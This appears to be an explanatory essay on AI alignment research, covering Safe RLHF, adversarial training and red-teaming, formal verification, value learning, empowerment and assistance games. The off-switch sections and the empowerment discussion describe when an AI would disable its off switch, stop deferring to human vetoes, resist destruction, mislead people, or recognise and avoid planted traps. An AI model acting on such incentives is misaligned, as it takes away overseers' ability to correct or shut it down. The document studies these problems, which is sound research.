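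Ng and Russell apply the premise to inverse reinforcement learning when they claim that a reward function is more transferable than a policy. Amodei and colleagues suggest something similar about side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so engineers could train the part of the objective that penalises side effects separately, over many tasks, and reuse it in a new robot. The Gradient adds that Ng and Russell's claim depends on having the right reward function to begin with. In the traffic simulator, the reward could be reused in larger networks without modification, but doing so caused problems.

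### If the technology changes

All of this assumes that future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for the same remedies to work. Some researchers doubt this and warn of a *paradigmatic gap*. They compare safety research with the efforts of nineteenth-century cities to deal with horse manure. New York had over 100,000 working horses in the 1890s, and their manure blew about as dust and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it, but electric trams and cars eliminated the problem and brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, that experts on manure removal had no way to prepare for.

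Even a problem that remains after such a change may need a different solution. Cars kill pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but traffic lights and airbags have little in common with the methods for stopping a bolting horse. In AI, the change might affect the separation between training and use, learning by small adjustments to a network's parameters, or the idea that a system has a definite task. IRL is vulnerable to this objection because it produces a reward function. If engineers stop using reward functions to build powerful systems, a better way to infer them may be of little use.

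The usual reply is that general-purpose AI may not require any fundamentally new idea, in which case researchers can already work on the systems that matter. If it does require one, the new systems will probably still use many existing techniques and inherit their problems. Proponents also argue that if powerful AI arrives soon, the technology will have had less time to change, and there will be less time for safety work afterwards. Preparing for that case can make sense even for someone who thinks a paradigm change is likely in the long run.

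Events since 2018, when this objection was current, have mostly favoured the reply. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks that learn by gradually adjusting their parameters, and reinforcement learning has become more important to them. In *Cyber Defence*, the New York Times journalist Cade Metz describes it as the method by which AI systems learn to write formal proofs. One large change is that today's assistants learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone gives them a reward, so by then they have largely learned that people dislike broken vases. The designer of a cleaning robot in 2016 could not assume that the robot would start with such knowledge. Work on teaching machines these common-sense constraints one penalty at a time has probably lost some of its value, while work on systems that exploit their rewards has kept its value.

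The history of particular techniques is better evidence than the analogy with horses. Researchers have tried to extend constrained reinforcement learning, adversarial training and formal verification from narrow systems to general ones, and they have met a different difficulty with each.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

An ordinary reinforcement learner will accept any amount of damage if the reward is high enough. Engineers often deal with this by writing an override. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot helicopter that gets too close to the ground ignores its learned policy and spins its propellers to gain height. *Constrained reinforcement learning* builds the limit into training instead. The designer specifies a *cost function*, which measures harm in the way that a reward function measures success, and a limit b. The computer then looks for a policy π that solves

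maximise expected reward(π), subject to expected cost(π) ≤ b.

For a helicopter, the cost might be 1 for every second spent below a safe height. The method works only if the designer can write down the harm in advance and the machine can measure it. Amodei and colleagues thought that hard-coded protection worked well where only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them. They doubted that anyone could list every way a system running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail.

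A language model has no built-in measure of harm, so Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a separate neural network to measure it. They believed theirs was the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with learning from human feedback. Paid annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, R, that scores helpfulness and a cost model, C, that scores harm. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one.

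Training then maximises R − λC, where λ is a penalty weight that changes as training goes on. Suppose someone asks for help with a serious crime and the model can either give full instructions or refuse and explain why. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | R | C | R − λC when λ = 0.5 | R − λC when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2 |

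Training favours the instructions at the lower weight and the refusal at the higher one. The algorithm raises the weight, λ, when the model's average cost is above the limit, and lowers it when the cost is safely below, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one.

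They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters. On their test prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The original was a weak assistant with a lot of room for improvement, but the result shows that the technique can work outside robotics.

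Dai and colleagues wanted every possible response to have a cost of zero or less, but they found this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and settled for a weaker constraint, a limit on the average cost. A model can meet this limit and still give some harmful responses. If 95 responses each have a cost of −1 and five harmful ones each have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45 and the model passes. To guard against this, the method adds a safety margin to the average before comparing it with zero. A margin of 0.5 would make this model fail, but somebody has to choose the margin, and it still doesn't rule out a rare and very harmful response.

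The measurements are also much less reliable than a height reading. Annotators agreed with one another about which response was safer 66.53% of the time, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall judgement of quality. The cost models matched the human rankings in 74% to 76% of cases, and distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones, a simpler task, with 85% to 96% accuracy. Dai and colleagues also trained the model only on single exchanges, whereas a general assistant may do harm over a long conversation or series of actions.

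Later work has concentrated on the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to respect its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tries to reduce the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates a response.

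*IR³* (2026) brings the same mathematics back to IRL. It uses a form of IRL on language models to separate the part of a learned reward that reflects good answers from the part that encourages reward hacking. One of its proposed remedies caps the hacking part and raises the penalty whenever the model exceeds the cap.

So the algorithm has moved from robots to language models almost unchanged, but the assumption that designers can measure the harm directly has not carried over. A guarantee about a learned cost model's output is only as good as the model is accurate, and a better constraint algorithm does not make the model more accurate.

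### Adversarial training

An attacker can sometimes alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives a completely different answer. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for this. For each training image, the computer searches for the small change that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the classifier to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

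the average over images of: max of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε.

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The method depends heavily on the limit ε. Because the change is tiny, a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat, and the computer can keep the old label without human review. The limit also defines the full set of attacks the classifier must withstand, so the search for attacks has definite bounds.

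Requests to a language model have no natural equivalent of ε. People can ask for the same harmful thing in countless ways, and changing one word can make a harmful request innocent. Developers have therefore relied on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and their successful attempts become training material. From their second round onwards, Dai and colleagues attacked the current version of their model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data didn't cover. They credit this with making the later models more harmless, so the fall in harmful responses to 2.45% was partly due to adversarial training.

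The attacks also made responses harder to judge. The cost model distinguished harmful from harmless responses with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, but only 84.54% in the second, which introduced red-team prompts. The test data also changed between rounds, and accuracy most likely fell because the new cases were closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Image classifiers don't face this difficulty, because the correct label for a slightly altered picture of a cat is never in doubt.

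A low average failure rate is also less reassuring when someone is looking for failures. If each attempt to misuse a model had an independent 2.45% chance of success, an attacker who made 28 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% would raise that number to about 693, which is still few for an attacker who automates the attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts fail every time and others work repeatedly, but a persistent attacker can learn which ones work. The potential harm has also grown since 2023. Metz reports that leading AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, so one successful request for help with an attack could do far more damage than anything Alpaca-7B could write.

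Amodei and colleagues saw a broader use for adversarial training. A learned reward function can have blind spots just as an image classifier can, and a system trained to maximise its reward will tend to find them, in effect acting as an attacker. They suggested giving the reward function a defender, a second system that searches for situations that the system in training rates highly but a human would rate badly. They added that the defender would have to be more powerful, in some subtle sense, than the system it checks. Developers can check a small model with a larger one, but the most capable model has no stronger model to check it.

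They also proposed planting weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, so that engineers could stop any system that exploited them. But they noted that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap, avoid it, and misbehave elsewhere. Adversarial training has carried over as a way to find and repair particular weaknesses. Its stronger promise, to protect against every attack within a range, depended on knowing that range.

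### Formal verification

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program works on every input the proof covers, not just the inputs someone tested. An engineer first writes a *specification*, which states exactly what the program must or must never do. A person or a machine then proves that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

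Formal verification had successes in narrow systems long before AI could help with it. Amodei and colleagues mention the verification of the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system. *CSLib* (2026), which introduces a library of formally checked computer science, describes seL4, the first operating system kernel with a full correctness proof. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. A drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team. The proof took more than 20 person-years and ran to about 480,000 lines of specification and proof, an effort that few companies could justify.

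Engineers succeeded in these cases because they could specify exactly what a fairly small program should do and somebody was willing to pay for the proof. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

Formal verification has since become much cheaper. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) forecast that AI would make it cheap enough for ordinary software. Kleppmann argued that proofs suit language models unusually well because a checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. The verification company Theorem soon provided an example with *lf-lean*, in which AI models had to translate 1,276 formal statements from a textbook and prove each translation correct. The models completed 97% on their own. Staff solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and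 the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months.

Much larger proofs followed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's AI wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days in September 2026. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that the proof contains 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is 27 times the length of the seL4 proof, although lines are a crude measure and machine-written proofs may be longer than necessary. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics confirmed the proof within about a day.

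Even with a proof checker, people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified the statement as well as the proof. A flawless proof of a slightly different statement would not have settled the hypothesis. Checking the statement is manageable in this case because mathematicians have agreed on what the hypothesis states for more than a century, and the statement is short compared with the proof's 17 million lines.

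Software is less tidy, but it sometimes also comes with something that can serve as a specification. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to verify 123 open-source libraries. Many such libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. It also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

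The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one family of processors, running in a simplified model of Linux, and they guarantee only the properties in each specification. For Theorem's translation task, a computer could derive the definition of a correct translation from the original text. But Metz points out that for most applications someone first has to write down how the software should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people start using it.

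The main obstacle to verifying a general-purpose assistant is that nobody has a specification for acting in a user's interests, although engineers can specify simpler properties, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. Inferring that specification from behaviour would bring back all the difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem. The proofs also apply to the code that an AI system writes rather than to the system itself, so a model could produce a verified program for a purpose that its user would hate.

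Verification can still help contain such a system. Amodei and colleagues suggested isolating an agent from its reward signal in a secure environment, or building a small and highly reliable core that keeps the rest of the system within bounds. DriveIRL's safety filter played a similar role. A verified kernel could prevent an AI agent from opening files it has no permission to read, whatever the agent's capabilities or goals. But if the agent has permission to send emails, the kernel won't stop it from sending manipulative ones.

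## The view that learning values from behaviour works only in narrow domains

Christiano doubts that a general-purpose system could learn what acting in a user's interests means through inverse reinforcement learning. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he examines a plan in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions as it goes. He thinks this can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

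### Goal inference with unlimited data

To isolate the difficulty from practical obstacles, Christiano imagines a computer with no limits on speed or memory, and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. No real dataset could come close. Even if the person saw just one of two things each minute, the table would need more than a billion billion rows to cover an hour. The *easy goal inference problem* is to use this table to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

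Christiano considers the problem wide open, even though the answer can be approximate and need not be a reward function. He thinks it would be very hard even if the person whose values are being inferred were making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

Human error makes it hard to infer values from behaviour. Christiano objects to Boltzmann rationality, which models people as rational agents with some noise added. He argues that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He suspects that any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, rather than the values researchers hoped to learn. He also doubts that describing how people depart from rationally pursuing their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely.

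### A manager who postpones hard decisions

Suppose a manager must decide whether to close a failing branch. The table shows that she would postpone the decision at 95 of every 100 weekly meetings. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, her utility for postponing must exceed her utility for deciding by ln(95/5), or about 2.9, so a system that accepts this result will help her postpone.

In another model, deciding is worth 1 more to her than postponing, but her dread of the confrontation adds 3.9 to the pull of postponing. The net pull is again 2.9, so this model predicts the same 95 postponements and fits equally well. If the dread is a weakness she would like to overcome, a system meant to help her should get the decision made.

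An assistant that only keeps her diary can use either model, because it only has to predict that she will postpone the item to next week and book the room again. An assistant that runs the branch for her needs the right model, and predictive accuracy, the usual test, can't identify it because both models score the same. If the assistant acted on perfectly accurate predictions of her behaviour, it would postpone the item 95 times in 100, as she does. To do better, it needs a model of which behaviour was a mistake, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

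The table also contains her answers to every possible question, and she might say that she regrets the delays. This supports the second model only if her words are a better guide to her wishes than her actions are, and she may just be saying what people expect of a good manager. Later work formalised the general point as an impossibility result.

Christiano nevertheless finds the approach particularly promising. Researchers can build systems today that infer what users want and help them get it, so they can study each difficulty concretely. They can also test whether control is keeping pace with capability by checking that AI can serve inferred goals in every domain where it can act effectively. By that measure control seems to be behind in 2026, when AI systems can write proofs of millions of lines but nobody can specify a user's interests. Christiano allows that IRL in simple domains might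 become a building block of a full solution, and that the solution might not even be very complicated, but he thinks this would take new ideas.

### Narrow domains with systematic mistakes

Simple noise models worked for Motional and Google Maps, which supports his claim about narrow domains. But people can make many systematic mistakes even in a narrow domain. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. If the owner finishes a packet of biscuits whenever there is one in the cupboard, the pantry will keep buying biscuits, even if the owner is trying to give them up. Experts make systematic mistakes too. In another of the paper's examples, an algorithm automates a radiologist's work by predicting diagnoses made in the moment, although everyone wants the radiologist's considered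 judgement.

Social media provides evidence about this view. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. This resembles IRL in treating behaviour as a sign of what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, asking whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one.

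The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected, although Twitter's experiments had found people spent more time on the platform with this ranking. Choosing which tweet to show next is a much smaller task than running a company, so the size of the domain cannot explain why IRL succeeded on the road. Whether people's mistakes in a domain are roughly random seems to matter more.

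Platforms could rank by what users say they want instead. When Milli and colleagues simulated this, angry and partisan content fell, but users may also have seen more content that agreed with their existing views. Someone still has to decide which evidence counts. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a person as an impulsive self and a long-run self, and treats the long-run self's preferences as the real ones. That may be sensible, but the model assumes which choices are mistakes rather than learning this from clicks.

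Economists have the same problem. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out that leaving people alone respects their choices but does little about their mistakes, while nudging them all the same way ignores their differences. They propose that algorithms act as thought partners and help people work out a view they would endorse on reflection. In the manager's case, an assistant might ask her what she expects to learn by waiting another week, which leaves the work of finding the mistake to her.

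### Accurate prediction without explanation

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well, and he asked what else controlling AI would require. Progress has largely met that expectation, at least in the laboratory. Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised psychological models.

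Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models smaller than Centaur on the same data. On familiar experiments, models with about a hundredth of Centaur's 70 billion parameters could match it. The eight main models gave people's actual choices a geometric average probability of 58% to 60% (calculated from the reported scores). On 18 experiments unlike those in training, the range was 36% to 45%, and the larger models did clearly better. Some of the drop may be because these experiments were harder, but prediction is evidently still weaker in unfamiliar situations, which an ambitious value learner would most need to handle.

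The models do respond to the content of an experiment. When Oh and Gobet hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned. But Oh and Gobet write that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

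Good predictions may still help psychologists build a better model of human error. Wherever a neural network predicts people better than a theory does, the theory is missing something. Oh and Gobet describe earlier work in which a network trained on about 13,000 risky choices rediscovered the S-shaped curve that prospect theory, an economic theory of decisions, uses for gains and losses. But even a perfect fit to that curve would not show whether a strong dislike of losses is a bias or part of what a person cares about. Christiano thought enough progress in cognitive science might answer such questions, but he thought it much more likely to show that they were badly posed.

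### Doing better than the people observed

The claim that a perfectly accurate model can only mimic is close to a theorem. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that exactly reproduces the mixture of behaviour in its training data cannot do better on average than the best of the experts who produced that data. The proof assumes each example is equally likely to come from any of the experts.

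Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained to imitate people can outperform them. They trained small language models on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. When the models almost always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Different players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most common move works like a majority vote and filters out many of the blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the games.

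In effect, this method has its own error model, which treats rare behaviour as a mistake, so it fails when the mistake is the common behaviour. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that the gain depends on the experts' errors being uncorrelated. Applied to the manager, who postpones 95 times in 100, the method would postpone every time.

Systems can also surpass people when success can be measured without reference to human behaviour. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not a mathematician would have thought of it, and Waymo can count crashes. Christiano's argument is weaker in such cases, because nobody has to infer the standard from what people do. There is no comparable test of whether a city is well designed. Planners can measure commuting times or rents, but in choosing which numbers to reward, they again face the problem of writing a good reward function by hand.

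### Shah's case against ambitious value learning

Shah included Christiano's essay in a series on value learning and concluded more broadly that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim. He expects that, without continuing feedback from people, a single function meant to cover every possible environment would extrapolate in ways they would not have wanted.

His *Future directions for ambitious value learning* surveys possible solutions. Researchers could assume a particular error, such as people giving too much weight to the immediate future. On that assumption, the manager is exaggerating how unpleasant this week's conversation would be, and a system could correct for it. Researchers could also infer people's biases and rewards together, study how the brain represents values, or write rules for cases where speech and action disagree. Each approach needs an assumption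 that does not come from behaviour. Shah accepts that any specific model of human error will be somewhat wrong, but hopes that a slightly wrong one might still lead to good outcomes. Another option is to limit the damage by optimising less, for instance by picking at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

Making the system uncertain about what people want does not help enough on its own. Once it has learned everything it can, it will average over the remaining possibilities and maximise the result, which is again a single function. If the two models of the manager remain equally likely, postponing scores higher by 0.5 × 2.9 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.95, so the system postpones, just as it would have done without considering the second model. Shah adds that most researchers don't regard uncertainty as a solution to this problem and value it for other reasons.

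Giving up the ambitious aim has a drawback. Shah notes that if safe methods cannot exceed human performance, economic pressure will probably lead developers to use unsafe ones that can. He prefers systems that try to do what people currently want, follow social norms, or learn people's goals within particular domains, with human feedback throughout.

Christiano has argued that narrow value learning could achieve more than it first appears. People have some fairly clear goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and better understanding what they want, even when their deepest values are obscure. A system could pursue these goals very capably without settling questions of population ethics, and could keep consulting its users as circumstances changed. It would still need a reliable idea of what control means, but that is less to learn than everything a person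 values.

### Preserving options when preferences are unclear

One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a system unsure of a person's preferences could default to maximising the person's agency, even though this would sometimes satisfy those preferences less well. Researchers have since developed this idea as *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used it to train assistants that increase a person's control over their surroundings instead of guessing their goal.

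Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to programming. Their assistant learns to write the predictable part of the code and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To find that point, they use a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of existing human-written code. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their running product is 0.65 after the third piece and 0.19 after the fourth, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant learns to stop after the third. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

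An assistant that completes whatever is predictable suits programming, because predictable code is usually routine. But if a manager keeps postponing a decision, that is predictable too, and the assistant would draft the email moving the decision to next week. An assistant designed to preserve her options would be no more neutral, because she already keeps them open by postponing.

A more careful version comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their system does not try to learn a person's actual goals. It considers many goals the person might have and estimates, for each, the chance C that they would achieve it if they wanted to, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

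power = log₂ of the sum of C² over all the possible goals.

Leaving out the discount, if the manager could certainly close, sell or keep the branch, her power would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the system closed the branch without asking, she would have one outcome left and no power. Now suppose she could certainly keep the branch, but her habit of postponing gives her only a 50% chance of closing it if she wanted to, and the same chance of selling it. The sum is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, and her power falls to about 0.6 bits. The system would then have a reason to help her decide, perhaps by proposing a deadline.

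A system that aims to empower her doesn't have to know which outcome she wants, but it still needs a model of how she would behave for each goal she might have. To estimate that model from her record, it would have to know what she wanted when she postponed, which is the original problem. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) likewise assumes a Boltzmann-rational person in its theory. So empowerment reduces what a system has to know about people's values, but the system still needs a model of their errors.

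Heitzig and Potham show that their system would behave in some desirable ways in simple cases. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and a delay would do little harm, it asks for confirmation once before acting. It usually lets people pause it. But it would probably prevent them from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help, and it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve more.

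An assistant that helps one person can also reduce other people's options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that her colleagues can't find one. They simulated assistants that move boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursues their own goals. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts.

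Heitzig and Potham therefore add up power across everyone affected and give extra weight to those with the least. With their inequality setting at 2, if four people each have two options and one of them is left with only one, no gain to the other three can make up for it. The designers have to choose this setting themselves, because a system that ignores people's actual goals cannot learn from those goals how to trade one person's options against another's.

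## The view that the machine should learn by cooperating with people

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, still want the machine to infer a reward function, but they think watching people is a poor way to do it. They would rather it learn while working with a person, who can teach it and veto its plans.

### A shared reward that only the person knows

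*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines learning by cooperation as a game between a human and a robot. The game extends the Markov decision process so that the next state depends on what both players do. The reward function includes a quantity θ, which represents the human's preferences. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows the actual value. They see each other's actions and receive the same reward, the human's. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

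An assistance game avoids two flaws in plain IRL, one of which is that the robot could adopt the human's reward function as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but if it adopted that reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, so it uses what it has learned to bring the person a cup.

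The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. A robot that watches someone make coffee efficiently doesn't learn where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. If the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to explain these things and the robot has a reason to ask, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

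### Teaching instead of performing

In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The robot starts with no information about which the person prefers and uses IRL to infer this.

| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
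|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove by example that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects them. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, since that is worth slightly more than the alternatives. The robot learns that the person prefers staples but not that the preference is tiny, so it makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one staple and one paperclip, they give up 0.02 in value but gain 4.10 from the robot's better choice.

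They also tested the idea in a simulation in which a human demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. The robot then started from a random place and acted alone, using maximum-entropy IRL to work out which areas were valuable. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there. A teaching demonstrator chose a path that would convey the whole reward function, which could mean visiting a second good area. Over 500 randomly chosen reward settings, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned most when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour, because a robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

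The human teacher in the experiment was simulated and programmed with how the robot would interpret its actions. The best pair of strategies in an assistance game depends on the two players being able to coordinate in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human's strategy.

Still, a robot that doesn't expect any teaching can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs a block at the side next, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot begins 80% sure of B. When the person places a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building A would certainly do this and someone building B would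 do it half the time. Its belief in A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33,

so it still thinks B more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person had started with the top block, the robot would have added the side one. The person therefore cannot prevent B, however carefully they choose.

A robot that expects the person to choose informative actions would instead infer A from a block at the side, because someone who wanted B could have made that clear with a block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this reasoning reveals the goal in a single step. Each goal in these games must have some action that can single it out, which is plausible for blocks but less so for a person's views on how to run a company.

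### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a machine a reason to accept correction. A machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that has a plan. The machine can carry out the plan without consulting a person, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

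Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the machine waits, a person who knows the plan's value allows it when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The machine gains 5 by leaving the switch alone, even without an instruction to obey. If it assigns a 99% probability to the plan being good, waiting is still worth 9.9, compared with 9.8 for acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

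This works because the veto carries information. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never do better than the best of the other two options.

People also press the wrong button sometimes. The table shows how much more the machine gains by waiting than by taking its next best option, assuming the person makes the wrong decision a fixed share of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar simplification.

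| Person's error rate | Machine 50% sure the plan is good | Machine 90% sure | Machine 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| 25% | 2.5 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.9 |

If the machine thinks the plan is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the person has error rate e, the gain from deferring to the person is 10 × (1 − p − e). The machine stops deferring once the person is more likely to be wrong than the machine is. Since p rises as the machine learns, it eventually stops letting a person with a constant error rate veto its plan.

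The original paper uses a relative of Boltzmann rationality, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who errs 12% of the time when the plan is worth plus or minus 10 would err 45% of the time when it is worth plus or minus 1. If the machine's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × (how steeply approval rises with the plan's value) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess).

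The first term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and the person's decisions track the plan's value more closely. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. But to tell a toddler from a competent adult who disagrees with it, the machine needs an accurate model of human error, which IRL also lacked. It will override good vetoes if it overestimates how often a person errs, and carry out bad plans that the person approved by mistake if it underestimates this.

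In simulations, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose assistant would. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

Deference can fail even if the person is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, which can give the machine an incentive to disable its off switch. The machine has no incentive to defer if it already sees everything the person sees. Giving the person more information can even make the machine defer less.

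### Carey's objection and the replies

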